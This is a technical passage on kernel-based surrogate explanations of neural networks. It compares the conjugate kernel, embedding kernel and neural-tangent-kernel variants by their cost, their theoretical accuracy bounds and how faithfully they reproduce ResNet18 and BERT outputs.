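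Some large language models show substantial repetition of this kind. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares each layer's activations with the next layer's for the same input to decide which layers to fine-tune. Some neighbouring layers had cosine similarities above 0.95, including layers 23 to 28 in one example. Such layers can still give different kernels. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so the angle between two inputs' activations could change by up to about 36 degrees from one layer to the next.

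### Including the logits

Engel and colleagues define the embedding kernel over hidden layers, but the layers they list for ResNet18 and BERT end with the output layer, whose activations are the logits. Including the logits makes the explanation partly circular, since two inputs then count as similar partly because the network gives them similar predictions.

Logits also contain an arbitrary offset. In the cat-and-dog network, the logits are (2.2, −0.6) for the new photo and (−0.1, 0.9) for the dog C, with an inner product of −0.76. Adding five to both output biases leaves the confidences for every photo unchanged, but it raises this inner product to 61.24 and the cosine between the two logit vectors from −0.37 to 0.95. A few logits may have little effect on a sum dominated by tens of thousands of early activations, but in an average of per-layer cosines the logit layer has the same weight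 as any other.

### Early layers and what they measure

The choice of layers also affects what kind of similarity the kernel measures. Akyürek and colleagues compared the layers of MT5-base by how high they ranked a training sentence that stated the fact in question. The embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token before any other processing, did best. Averaging those vectors over a text ignores word order, so the score mostly reflects which words two texts share. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from this lexical similarity.

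This result does not show that the first layer is the best choice for explanations in general. The task favours word overlap because sentences that state the same fact tend to contain the same names, and a standard keyword search that did not use the model did even better than the first layer. Explaining why a model judged a sentence ungrammatical would probably require a later layer.

Similarity in later layers can be harder to recognize. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) takes a web text about training for ice climbing and finds its ten nearest neighbours among 2,048 web texts by activation cosine, once at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and once at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, two language models from different developers. The two lists shared seven texts, while two random lists of ten would share about 0.05 on average. The neighbours looked arbitrary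 to a reader, but the agreement shows that they were not. This is one example, and agreement between two models is not evidence that the shared similarity determines either model's predictions.

### Sensitivity to backgrounds

Engel and colleagues report that their embedding kernel was consistently sensitive to background pixels. They used each kernel to find the five training images most similar to a test image, with ResNet18 as the network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, as the dataset. One test image showed a puppy on a pink background, and the network correctly classified it as a dog. Many of the images found with the embedding kernel were also largely pink, while the other kernels turned up many dogs looking at the camera, like the puppy.

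Engel and colleagues caution that their choice of layers may have caused this. This is plausible because their list includes many early layers. An early convolution responds to colours and edges at each position in the image, and the inner product compares the two images position by position. A background that covers most of the picture therefore supplies most of the terms in the inner product. However, the evidence is a visual inspection of selected images, and they leave the effect of layer choice to later work.

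An analyst could test the explanation by removing the early layers, or normalizing each layer separately, and checking whether the pink images disappear from the results. An early layer can represent a pink background that later layers ignore, so the analyst would have to test separately whether the background affects the prediction, for example by changing it and seeing whether the logits change. Sensitivity to early-layer features can be useful when a small visual detail does determine the prediction, as with images deliberately marked to mislead the network.

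## How gradient-based kernels extend the last-layer kernel

The conjugate kernel (CK) is one term of a larger kernel that involves every layer. The features of this larger kernel are gradients, the lists of an output's derivatives with respect to each parameter. For a network with one output f, the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is

eNTK(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where ∇f(x) has one entry per parameter. The entries for the output layer contribute the CK, including the extra 1 for the bias. Qadeer and colleagues use E for the contribution of all the earlier layers:

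eNTK(x, x′) = CK(x, x′) + E(x, x′)

The remainder E is also a kernel, because it is the inner product of the remaining gradient entries. It is zero if the earlier layers are frozen and the gradient is taken only over the output layer's parameters.

### A network with two parameters

Suppose a network computes f(x) = v relu(ux), with u = 1 and v = 3, and we compare the inputs 1 and 2. The derivative with respect to v is the hidden activation, which is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. The product of these activations, 2, is the CK. The derivative with respect to u is vx while the unit is active, which gives 3 and 6, with a product of 18. The eNTK is the sum of the two products, 20.

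These values predict how a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. A gradient step of size 0.001 that raises the output for input 1 adds 0.001 to v and 0.003 to u. The output for input 2 becomes 3.001 × 1.003 × 2 ≈ 6.02, a rise of about 0.001 × 20. If u stays fixed, the rise is 0.001 × 2, as the CK predicts.

The prediction is approximate because the gradients change as the parameters move. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, and the trained network equals a predictor built from it. For finite networks, Engel and colleagues cite an equivalence that requires summing the eNTKs from every training step. They use only the eNTK from the end of training, so this equivalence does not guarantee that their surrogate matches the network.

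The split between the CK and the remainder also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. With u = 3 and v = 1, the network computes the same function, but the CK is 18 and the remainder is 2. With both parameters equal to √3, each part is 6 and the total falls from 20 to 12. A large remainder is therefore not evidence that the early layers matter more to a prediction.

### What each layer contributes

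In a fully connected network, the derivative with respect to a weight is the activation entering through that weight, times the output's sensitivity to the unit that receives it. Let a(x) be the list of activations entering a layer, and s(x) the list of the output's sensitivities to the layer's units, before the activation function. As Qadeer and colleagues derive, the layer contributes

(1 + ⟨a(x), a(x′)⟩) × ⟨s(x), s(x′)⟩

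to the eNTK, where the 1 comes from the biases. For the output layer, a(x) is the list of final features and the sensitivity is 1, so the formula gives the CK. For the hidden layer in the example, which has no bias, it gives (1 × 2) × (3 × 3) = 18.

Apart from the 1, the first factor is the similarity that an embedding kernel adds up. The eNTK multiplies it by a second similarity, which measures whether the output depends on the layer's units in the same way for both inputs. Two photos with the same background may have similar early activations, but that layer adds little to the eNTK if the output is sensitive to different units for each photo. If the sensitivities point in opposite directions, the layer's contribution is negative.

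The eNTK still includes some activations that don't affect the network's output. An activation counts towards the first factor even if all the weights leaving it are zero, because the output would change if training changed those weights. The CK has the same property, since it counts every final feature regardless of its output weight.

The formula also saves computation. Two layers of 128 units have 16,384 weights between them, but the two inner products need only 256 multiplications. Qadeer and colleagues use this to compute the eNTK of fully connected networks without writing out the gradients. Convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions in an image, so their gradients do not factor as simply.

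### Networks with several outputs

A classifier with C classes has a gradient for each logit, so each pair of inputs has a C × C table of eNTK values. For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, the full matrix has 250 billion entries, which take up about a terabyte at four bytes each.

The trace NTK (trNTK) of Engel and colleagues reduces each table to one number. It adds the values for matching classes and normalizes the result:

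trNTK(x, x′) = Σ_c ⟨∇f_c(x), ∇f_c(x′)⟩ / ( √(Σ_c |∇f_c(x)|²) √(Σ_c |∇f_c(x′)|²) )

This kernel is the cosine between two vectors, each of which joins the gradients of all C logits for one input. The kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 shrinks by a factor of 100, to about 10 gigabytes.

The output layer contributes C times the CK to the numerator. Each class has its own output weights and bias, which affect only that class's logit, so each of the C matching pairs contributes the CK once. In the cat-and-dog network, the new photo and cat B have a CK of 7, or 8 with the bias, so the output layer contributes 14 or 16.

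The normalization comes after the sum, so the output layer's contribution to the trNTK depends on how large its gradients are relative to those of the other layers. Normalizing also discards vector length, as it does for the CK. In the two-parameter network, the inputs 1 and 2 have a trNTK of 20 / √(10 × 40) = 1, so a surrogate based on it must give both the same output, although the network's outputs are 3 and 6.

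The pseudo-NTK (pNTK) is cheaper because it needs only one gradient per input, that of the sum of the logits:

pNTK(x, x′) = (1/C) ⟨∇Σ_c f_c(x), ∇Σ_c f_c(x′)⟩

In the pNTK, the output layer contributes one copy of the CK. Engel and colleagues cite a proof that the pNTK approximates the full eNTK in wide ReLU networks, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. The proof covers networks with random initial weights, before any training.

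The pNTK can be a misleading explanation of a classifier because it uses the gradient of the sum of the logits, while softmax confidences depend only on differences between logits. The sum can change without affecting those differences. If a two-class network has opposite output weights for its classes, the sum is constant, so the sum's gradient with respect to the hidden layers is zero and the pNTK reduces to the CK. The hidden layers may still have a large effect on the confidences.

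### Shortening the gradients

ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so each gradient has about 11 million entries. Engel and colleagues shorten each gradient to 10,240 entries by multiplying it by a random matrix, whose entries are either drawn from a normal distribution or set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each entry of the shortened gradient is a random weighted sum of all the original entries. When we multiply the sums for two inputs, the products of different entries average to zero, so the result is, on average, the inner product of the original gradients.

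With 10,240 such sums, the typical error in the cosine between two unrelated gradients is about 1/√10,240, or 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many sums. Engel and colleagues compared the projected and exact trNTK for ResNet18 and BERT-base, and found that larger errors were exponentially rarer. They fitted the exponential curve by eye and know of no proof of its form. An error of 0.01 hardly affects a broad comparison, but it can change which five training images rank as nearest if many are almost equally similar.

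### Computing costs

The table shows how the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs N, classes C and parameters P. F is the time for one pass through the network, K is the length of a projected gradient, and d is the number of final features. The rows for gradient kernels come from the analysis by Engel and colleagues, and the CK row is based on multiplying the feature matrix by its transpose.

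| Kernel | Computing features | Projecting them | Comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK | NF | none | N²d |
| Full eNTK | NCF | none | N²C²P |
| trNTK | NCF | none | N²CP |
| pNTK | NF | none | N²P |
| Projected trNTK | NCF | NCKP | N²CK |
| Projected pNTK | NF | NKP | N²K |

Engel and colleagues measured these times on A100 graphics processors:

| Network | trNTK | Projected trNTK | Projected pNTK |
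|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Another convolutional network | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

The number of multiplications does not explain these gaps. Projecting the gradients takes NCKP multiplications, which reduces the count for the exact trNTK by at most a factor of N/K. That factor is about 5 for ResNet18's 50,000 images and about 1 for BERT's 9,515 sentences, while the measured factors are about 350 and 3,300.

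Memory probably explains part of the difference. The exact gradients of ten logits for 50,000 images would fill about 22 terabytes, while the projected ones fit in 20 gigabytes. The software also matters, because Engel and colleagues used an efficient existing package for the projections but computed the exact kernels of ResNet18 and BERT one layer at a time, which they now consider suboptimal. The gap was still large for the third network, where they did not use that method. A better implementation might make the exact trNTK much faster than in these measurements.

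The CK would still take far less compute because it needs only forward passes. Training BERT for ten epochs took a few minutes, and each epoch includes a forward pass on every training sentence, so computing the final features for the whole dataset takes less than a tenth of the training time.

Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trNTK for networks with few outputs. The computation it requires grows with the number of classes, so they think the projected pNTK may be the only feasible gradient kernel for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

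### Theory: how much accuracy the CK loses

Qadeer and colleagues ask how much accuracy a predictor loses if it uses the CK instead of the eNTK. They fit both predictors to the true values or labels. A CK predictor is a weighted sum of the final features, and an eNTK predictor can reproduce it by giving the earlier layers' gradients a weight of zero. The CK's functions are therefore a subspace of the eNTK's, so the best eNTK fit has a training error no higher than that of the best CK fit, in both regression and classification.

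The order can reverse on new inputs. For regression, Qadeer and colleagues consider a smooth function of one variable, with evenly spaced training points and a test grid that is r times finer. They assume that each predictor's error, the target minus the prediction, only rises or only falls between neighbouring training points. They then prove that

eNTK test error ≤ √(2r) × CK test error

CK test error ≤ √(2r)/(1 − b) × eNTK test error

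Here b is a number below 1 such that the root mean square of the eNTK's fitted values over the training points is at most b times that of the target values.

The factor √2 comes from assuming that the error only rises or only falls between two training points. The error between them is then never larger than the larger of the errors at the two points, which keeps the test error to at most √2 times the training error. The factor √r bounds the training error in terms of the test error, and it arises because the training points make up only about one in r of the test points.

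The second inequality is weaker than it seems. If the eNTK's training error is 1% of the target's size, b is at least √(1 − 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995, and 1/(1 − b) is about 20,000. But a predictor that always outputs zero has a training error equal to the target's size, only 100 times the eNTK's. The best CK fit can't have a larger error, because the CK can also express the zero function. For every b, this argument bounds the training error at least as tightly as 1/(1 − b) does. It would also work for a kernel that kept only one of the network's final features, so the theorem does not show that the final layer retains what matters.

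A second version of the theorem limits how steeply the errors may change, instead of requiring them to rise or fall steadily. This version adds to the squared error a term inversely proportional to the square of the number of training intervals.

The classification results cover points on a two-dimensional grid. One result requires the fitted scores to change at a limited rate and every test point to share its label with at least one corner of the surrounding grid cell. The bound on the CK's test loss contains a constant that depends on the largest gap between the two models' scores on the training points, so calculating the bound requires fitting both models first.

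Qadeer and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for classification almost rule out ReLU networks. The derivative with respect to a hidden unit's bias is zero while the unit is off and jumps to another value when it switches on. The eNTK's features are therefore discontinuous, while the CK's remain continuous. Most image classifiers use ReLU, and photographs do not lie on a grid where training points surround each test point. The theorems therefore don't cover the networks that analysts usually want to explain.

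### The regression experiments

Qadeer and colleagues tested the CK and eNTK on e^(sin 2πx), e^(3x) and cos(e^(3x)), with x between −1 and 1. The last function is hard to fit because it oscillates quickly near 1. They divided the range into 200 training intervals and 600 test intervals, so r was 3. For each function, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 128 units and the smooth Tanh activation, then fitted predictors with both kernels of each trained network.

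Both kernel predictors had much lower test errors than the networks, and the difference between the kernels was small in comparison. The eNTK was slightly more accurate on the first function, but neither kernel was consistently better. The results were similar with 256 units per layer.

The small difference between the kernels is an experimental finding about these three functions, and the theorem does not explain it. A network of this size has 33,409 parameters, and there were only 201 training points, so the eNTK would normally have enough features to fit all the training values exactly. In that case, b cannot be below 1 and the second inequality does not apply.

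With ReLU instead of Tanh, the kernels lost their advantage. The eNTK had higher test errors than the networks, and the CK's were only slightly lower. Qadeer and colleagues attribute the eNTK's errors to its many discontinuous features, which can fit the training values closely and still predict poorly between them. A larger set of features therefore does not always improve prediction.

Fitting the CK's features directly gave a test error several orders of magnitude lower than inverting its Gram matrix. The two methods give the same function in exact arithmetic, but forming the Gram matrix squares the singular values of the feature matrix. If those values range from 1 down to 10⁻⁶, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues as small as 10⁻¹². A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ is then one part in 10,000 of the smallest eigenvalue, compared with one part in 10 billion of the smallest singular value. The direct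 method is practical for the CK, which has only 129 features here, including the bias. Qadeer and colleagues consider the eNTK to have too many features for this method.

They also trained small convolutional networks to separate two classes of images, 33 times on each of two datasets, and computed both kernels at intervals during training. Both kernel predictors became accurate earlier in training than the networks, though the CK typically took longer than the eNTK. The gradients of the earlier layers therefore seem to hold useful information before it appears in the final features.

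### Better predictions can mean worse explanations

These comparisons measure error against the true function or the correct labels, but an explanation of a network has to match the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose the true value at some input is 1.00, the network predicts 0.80, and the CK and eNTK predictors give 0.99 and 1.01. The two kernel predictors nearly agree and are both more accurate than the network, but neither reproduces its prediction.

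The regression results are thus evidence that these particular predictors are not faithful to the network. If a network's test error is 0.1 and a kernel predictor's is 0.001, their predictions must differ by at least 0.099 on the same measure.

This does not count against the CK itself, because an analyst can usually choose a CK surrogate's weights to reproduce the network's own output layer without the eNTK's extra features. Those features could still help a surrogate fitted to labels, but testing this requires measuring faithfulness directly.

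### The two kernels in uncertainty estimates

Wilson and colleagues compare the two kernels as tools for estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions. Their method replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. It considers random changes to those parameters, keeps the changes that still fit the training data, and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty. This spread depends on the CK if only the output layer may change, and on the eNTK if every layer may change.

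Wilson and colleagues compare the kernels in theory using the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the training data before fitting them, so lower values are better. They calculate its limit for random networks whose layer widths grow in proportion to the number of training points. With suitable settings, the last-layer kernel and the eNTK both approach the lowest possible value when the width is much larger than the number of training points. When the width is much smaller, only the eNTK does. This second case is common. For example, the image classifier ResNet50 has 2,048 final features and is usually trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. However, the theorem assumes that the target values are noise unrelated to the inputs, so the result does not show how well either kernel captures a real pattern.

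In experiments with trained networks, the eNTK's advantage disappeared and the CK reached a lower free energy. The definition of free energy helps explain this result. It combines a penalty for misfitting the data with a penalty for flexibility, which is the logarithm of a determinant. Both models start from the trained network's predictions, so the misfit penalty nearly vanishes once the network fits its training data. At the same settings, the flexibility penalty is at least as high for the eNTK as for the CK, because adding the remainder E to the CK cannot reduce the determinant. By this measure, a kernel with even fewer features would do at least as well.

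The practical tests are better evidence. Wilson and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either kernel on nine regression datasets and four image-classification tasks. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and measured how well the spread of predictions separated correct answers from mistakes. The full network scored 0.842 and the last layer 0.823 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), a difference within the variation over five runs. The last-layer method took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55, and 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71.

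For estimating uncertainty, then, the earlier layers' gradients add a lot of computation for little measurable benefit. The tests are weaker evidence about explanations, because both methods start from the network's predictions and never have to reproduce them from similarities to training examples. Two kernels can also give equally useful uncertainty estimates while ranking the training examples differently.

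## Which kernel best reproduces the network's outputs

To find out which kernel is most faithful to a network, an analyst has to build a surrogate from each kernel and compare its outputs with the network's on the same inputs. Engel and colleagues did this for the trace NTK (trNTK), the embedding kernel (Em), the conjugate kernel (CK) and three variants of the gradient kernels. The trNTK ranked first on their main measure, but the ranking depends on the measure and on how the surrogates are fitted.

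### The design of the comparison

Engel and colleagues compute each kernel on a trained classifier and fit a kernel linear surrogate to the labels the network was trained on. Only the kernel changes between surrogates, so a difference in faithfulness comes either from the kernel or from how well the fitting procedure suits it.

The full comparison covers ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photos and BERT-base on CoLA, a set of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. The ResNet18 weights came from a public repository, and the network classifies 93.07% of the 10,000 test photos correctly. For BERT, Engel and colleagues took public pretrained weights, replaced the last layer with a new two-class layer, and trained every layer for ten epochs. They repeated this with four random seeds. These networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training sentences and averaged 83.4% on the test sentences.

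### Three measures of agreement

The main measure is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It uses the probability that each model gives to the correct class of each test input. A pair of test inputs is concordant if both models give the higher probability to the same member of the pair, and discordant if they do not. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

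It is 1 if the two models put all the inputs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

The difference in test accuracy is the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's. The shared misclassification rate is the number of inputs that both models put in the same wrong class, divided by the number that at least one of them gets wrong.

Suppose a two-class network and three surrogates give these probabilities to the correct class of four test photos:

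| Test photo | Network | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Difference in accuracy | | 0 | 0 | +25 points |
| Shared misclassification | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Surrogate 1 makes the same decisions as the network and only swaps the order of D and E. That makes one of the six pairs discordant, so the rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Surrogate 2 has the same rank correlation and accuracy, but it disagrees with the network about F, which only the network gets right, and G, which only the surrogate gets right. Surrogate 3 has a perfect rank correlation but still disagrees with the network about G.

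Engel and colleagues value a τ of 1 because it means that some increasing function converts the surrogate's probabilities into the network's. They fit straight lines or S-shaped curves on half of the test set and check them on the other half. For surrogate 3, the function would have to turn 0.60 into 0.30. The attributions would still add up to the surrogate's logit, so an analyst can read them as shares of the network's logit only if the two logits agree without conversion.

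Using only the correct class also hides some disagreements. If a network gives a photo of a cat 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", a surrogate that gives 60% for "cat" and 40% for "truck" scores the same as one that matches the network exactly. Engel and colleagues acknowledge this and report the shared misclassification rate partly to make up for it.

### Equal accuracy and faithfulness

A kernel surrogate can match a network's test accuracy without reproducing its predictions, so Engel and colleagues reject earlier evaluations that judged surrogates by test accuracy. For example, ResNet18 misclassifies 693 test photos and its trNTK surrogate about 723. Their accuracies differ by 0.3 percentage points, but if none of those mistakes coincided, the two models would label 1,416 photos differently. The same objection applies to the prediction errors that Qadeer and colleagues compared.

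In practice, the surrogates that came closest to a network's accuracy did not always have the highest rank correlation (τ) with its outputs. Engel and colleagues fitted trNTK surrogates to eight combinations of network and dataset, and τ ranged from 0.700 to 0.882. The highest value was for a small convolutional network that distinguished two kinds of clothing, although the surrogate's error rate was 4.2%, about twice the network's 2.05%. The surrogate for a fully connected network that distinguished two handwritten digits came within 0.03 percentage points of the network's accuracy, but τ was only 0.708.

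### The ranking, and a measure that reverses it

| Kernel | ResNet18, rank correlation | ResNet18, shared misclassification | BERT, rank correlation | BERT, shared misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Unnormalized trNTK | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trNTK | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pNTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Em | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
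| CK | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

By rank correlation, the trNTK is the most faithful kernel for both networks, and the CK is much less faithful. Every surrogate's accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the network's, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed these differences.

The trNTK's lead over Em on ResNet18 is only 0.008 and comes from a single trained network, which is too little to mean much. Engel and colleagues report two scores for the trNTK on BERT, 0.809 in this comparison and 0.78 elsewhere in the same paper, and these differ by more than that lead. The differences between kernels on BERT are more reliable, since the standard errors are 0.009 for the trNTK, 0.02 for Em and 0.04 for the CK. But the four BERT networks all started from the same pretrained weights, so these errors don't include the variation between separately pretrained models.

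Shared misclassification gives a different order. Em does best on ResNet18, and the CK does best on BERT, where the trNTK is near the bottom. We can convert these rates into numbers of disagreements. With two classes, two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same class. If the models make S mistakes in total and their shared misclassification rate is R, they therefore disagree about

S(1 − R) / (1 + R)

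inputs. BERT makes about 174 mistakes on the 1,049 test sentences, and each surrogate makes about as many. The trNTK surrogate thus disagrees with the network about roughly 69 sentences, the Em surrogate about 26 and the CK surrogate about 16. An analyst who wants to explain why BERT called a sentence ungrammatical would have a surrogate with the wrong verdict about four times as often with the trNTK as with the CK.

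The kernels perform more similarly on ResNet18. A similar calculation gives about 150 disagreements for Em and about 200 each for the trNTK and the CK, so all three surrogates choose the network's class for roughly 98% of the photos. They differ mainly in the order of their confidences.

Most of that order concerns photos that the network classifies correctly. At 93.07% accuracy, it classifies both of two randomly chosen test photos correctly 87% of the time. A trained classifier gives many such photos a probability close to 1, and a swap between 0.9999 and 0.9990 lowers τ as much as one between 0.95 and 0.30. Swaps between such close probabilities don't matter for explaining why the network chose "dog", though they do for explaining why it was slightly less sure about one dog than another.

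### What two unrelated models would score

A rank correlation (τ) of 0.7 or 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the value for two unrelated models. Engel and colleagues give a baseline of 0.5, from a thought experiment in which two independent models are almost always right and each outputs a number close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other, plus a little noise. Half of all pairs of inputs contain one from each class, and both models order nearly all of these in the same way. The order within each class is random, so the models agree on the remaining pairs about as often as they disagree, and τ is 0.5. Pearson correlation, which Yeh and colleagues used to measure faithfulness, would be close to 1 for the same two models, and this is a good reason to prefer τ.

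However, the baseline does not fit the measure that Engel and colleagues describe. In the thought experiment, the models agree because both outputs depend on the input's class. An accurate model assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, whichever class that is, so this source of agreement disappears. If the two models also made their mistakes independently, the expected τ would be 0.

Real models tend to find the same inputs difficult, which raises the baseline again. Suppose two models with ResNet18's accuracy make exactly the same mistakes, give every mistake a lower probability than every correct answer, and otherwise order the photos at random. Only the pairs with one mistake and one correct answer then contribute, and

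τ = 2 × 0.9307 × 0.0693 ≈ 0.13

For BERT's accuracy, the result is 0.28. All the published scores are higher, so the surrogates must also match their networks on which correct answers are more certain. But a separately trained network might match on that too, because a blurred photo is harder for any model. If a surrogate follows its own network no more closely than a network trained with a different seed does, its score mostly measures how difficult the inputs are. This comparison is missing, although Engel and colleagues could have made it with their four BERT networks and the hundred copies of each of their smaller ones.

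### Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs

A surrogate that is supposed to copy a network could learn from the network's outputs instead of the labels. Engel and colleagues tried this too, and the rank correlations changed as follows:

| Kernel | ResNet18, labels → outputs | BERT, labels → outputs |
|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 0.776 → 0.442 | 0.809 → 0.50 |
| Unnormalized trNTK | 0.658 → no value given | 0.5 → 0.31 |
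| Projected trNTK | 0.737 → 0.444 | 0.800 → 0.50 |
| Projected pNTK | 0.407 → 0.671 | 0.72 → 0.43 |
| Em | 0.768 → 0.472 | 0.65 → 0.40 |
| CK | 0.630 → 0.629 | 0.52 → 0.38 |

On ResNet18, the earlier ranking is nearly reversed. The projected pNTK moves from last to first, the CK is a close second, and the trNTK falls to last. On BERT, the trNTK still leads the CK, but the gap shrinks from 0.29 to 0.12.

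Most of the scores fell, which is strange because a model trained to imitate another should usually end up closer to it. Engel and colleagues speculate that fitting to labels works better because the surrogate then solves the same optimization problem as the network did. A change of optimizer could also explain the drop. They fitted the original surrogates with SGDClassifier, a scikit-learn program that learns by small gradient steps and accepts only class labels as targets. If the new targets had been the network's predicted classes, they would have differed from the labels for fewer than 1% of BERT's training sentences, and the scores should hardly have changed. The new targets were therefore probably logits or probabilities, which would have required different software. In that case, the two sets of scores differ in the optimizer as well as in the targets.

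A score depends on both the kernel and the fitting procedure. On ResNet18, the procedure matters more than the kernel. Changing the procedure shifts the trNTK's score by 0.33, while the trNTK and CK scores differ by 0.15 when both kernels are fitted to labels.

### Why the conjugate kernel scores low

An unnormalized CK surrogate with the right weights reproduces the network's logits exactly if the training features span the output weights. Its rank correlation and shared misclassification rate would then both be 1. The CK's lower scores of 0.630 and 0.52 therefore can't be due to information missing from the final layer.

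Fitting to labels could contribute to the low scores but is unlikely to explain them alone. If a linear rule separates the training classes perfectly, the classification loss has no minimum at finite weights, because larger weights always reduce it slightly. The labels then don't determine the network's own output weights, and the result depends on when the fitting stops. However, when the targets are the network's outputs instead of labels, the CK's score is the same on ResNet18 and lower on BERT. This comparison is uncertain because the optimizer may have changed along with the targets.

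Cosine normalization is a plausible second explanation because it can distort confidences without changing decisions. This would explain why the CK on BERT gets nearly all the decisions right but orders the confidences poorly. The trNTK and Em are also normalized, but they may lose less information. Each is normalized by the length of a joined list whose parts need not grow in proportion, so the parts' relative sizes can preserve some information about the length of the final features.

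The published data can't test this, because every CK surrogate in the comparison is normalized. Only the trNTK has both versions, and normalization raised its rank correlation from 0.658 to 0.776 on ResNet18 and from about 0.5 to 0.809 on BERT. That result doesn't carry over to the CK, because the unnormalized CK has an exact solution the optimizer can find. Normalization also may not explain much on BERT. In the standard implementation, BERT's final features pass through a Tanh activation, which keeps each of them between −1 and 1. If most are close to one of these limits, all the feature vectors have nearly the same length, and normalizing them changes little.

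The optimizer could cause the same pattern. Let K be the Gram matrix of the training inputs, a the surrogate's weights for one class and y the targets, so that the surrogate's outputs on the training inputs are f = Ka. For half the squared error, a gradient step of size η changes the weights by −ηK(f − y), and so changes the outputs by

−ηK²(f − y)

Each step therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ². The step size η has to be small enough for the largest eigenvalue, so a pattern whose eigenvalue is 1% of the largest takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn as the pattern with the largest eigenvalue. If an output layer is trained directly on the features, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ instead, and the same pattern takes only about 100 times as many steps.

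The same difficulty arises with the classification loss, although it behaves less simply. An optimizer would quickly learn the few dominant, label-related patterns that Fan and Wang found in a trained CK, and so get most decisions right. It would take much longer to learn the small differences within a class, which determine the order of the confident predictions. SGDClassifier also penalizes large weights by default, which suppresses the patterns with small eigenvalues most strongly. Engel and colleagues do not report the strength of this penalty. With ten classes, SGDClassifier also fits ten separate yes-or-no models, whereas the network's ten logits are trained together through a softmax.

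The effects of normalization and optimization therefore remain confounded. An analyst could separate them with little computation, because the CK needs only forward passes. The analyst would start with the exact surrogate, which uses unnormalized kernel values and weights solved from the network's own output layer. Normalizing the kernel and solving directly for the best weights would show how much normalization worsens the match to the network's outputs. Fitting the unnormalized kernel with SGDClassifier would show how much the optimizer worsens it.

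### Many small attributions

Engel and colleagues drew box plots of each class's attributions for a selection of test images and found that no small group of training images dominates a logit. For the trNTK, the average attribution always lay within the middle half of the values. A few very large attributions would have pulled the average out of that range.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the dog images together add 5 to the dog logit, each adds 0.001 on average. Five images with ten times the average attribution would add 0.05, or 1% of the total, so showing a user only those five would leave out nearly all of the sum.

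Large contributions can also cancel. In one example, ResNet18 and its trNTK surrogate both classified an inflatable boat as a frog. In the surrogate, the cat logit received the largest positive contribution, but training images of other classes subtracted so much from it that the frog logit ended up higher. Looking only at the nearest images would have missed this cancellation.

Engel and colleagues attribute the even spread to cosine normalization. For every kernel they plotted both with and without it, the attributions of most images lie in a much narrower range when the kernel is not normalized.

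The spread also depends on the choice of weights, which the predictions don't determine. The unnormalized CK has 512 final features, so any exact surrogate can be rewritten with nonzero weights on at most 512 training images per logit, about 1% of CIFAR-10, and still give identical predictions. The finding that many images contribute to a prediction therefore applies to these fitted surrogates, and doesn't establish that the network itself depends on thousands of images.

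Engel and colleagues suggest recovering short explanations with a nearest-neighbour surrogate, which would classify an input by the labels of the few most similar training images. Those images would fully account for the surrogate's output, but its faithfulness to the network would need a separate test. They ran no study with human users, so the comparison doesn't show which kernel's explanations people understand or use well.

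### Inputs designed to mislead

A surrogate that matches the network on test images, which come from the same source as the training images, can still fail on other images. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and built support vector machines, another kind of kernel classifier, from the networks' NTKs. They searched for small changes to the pixels that would cause mistakes. The support vector machines were much more vulnerable to these changes than the networks were. As the permitted change increased, their error rates also grew differently from the networks', both when the images were altered to fool the model being tested and when they were altered to fool another model.

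Engel and colleagues believe that this limitation extends to kernel linear surrogates, which they did not attack. The networks were also unusual, with three layers of 100 sigmoid units, because attacking an NTK model requires second derivatives that ReLU networks lack. The experiment is still a reason not to use an NTK surrogate to explain why an attack on a network failed or succeeded. An exact CK surrogate would not have this problem, since it computes the same function as the network on altered images too.

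### When a kernel can approximate the network at all

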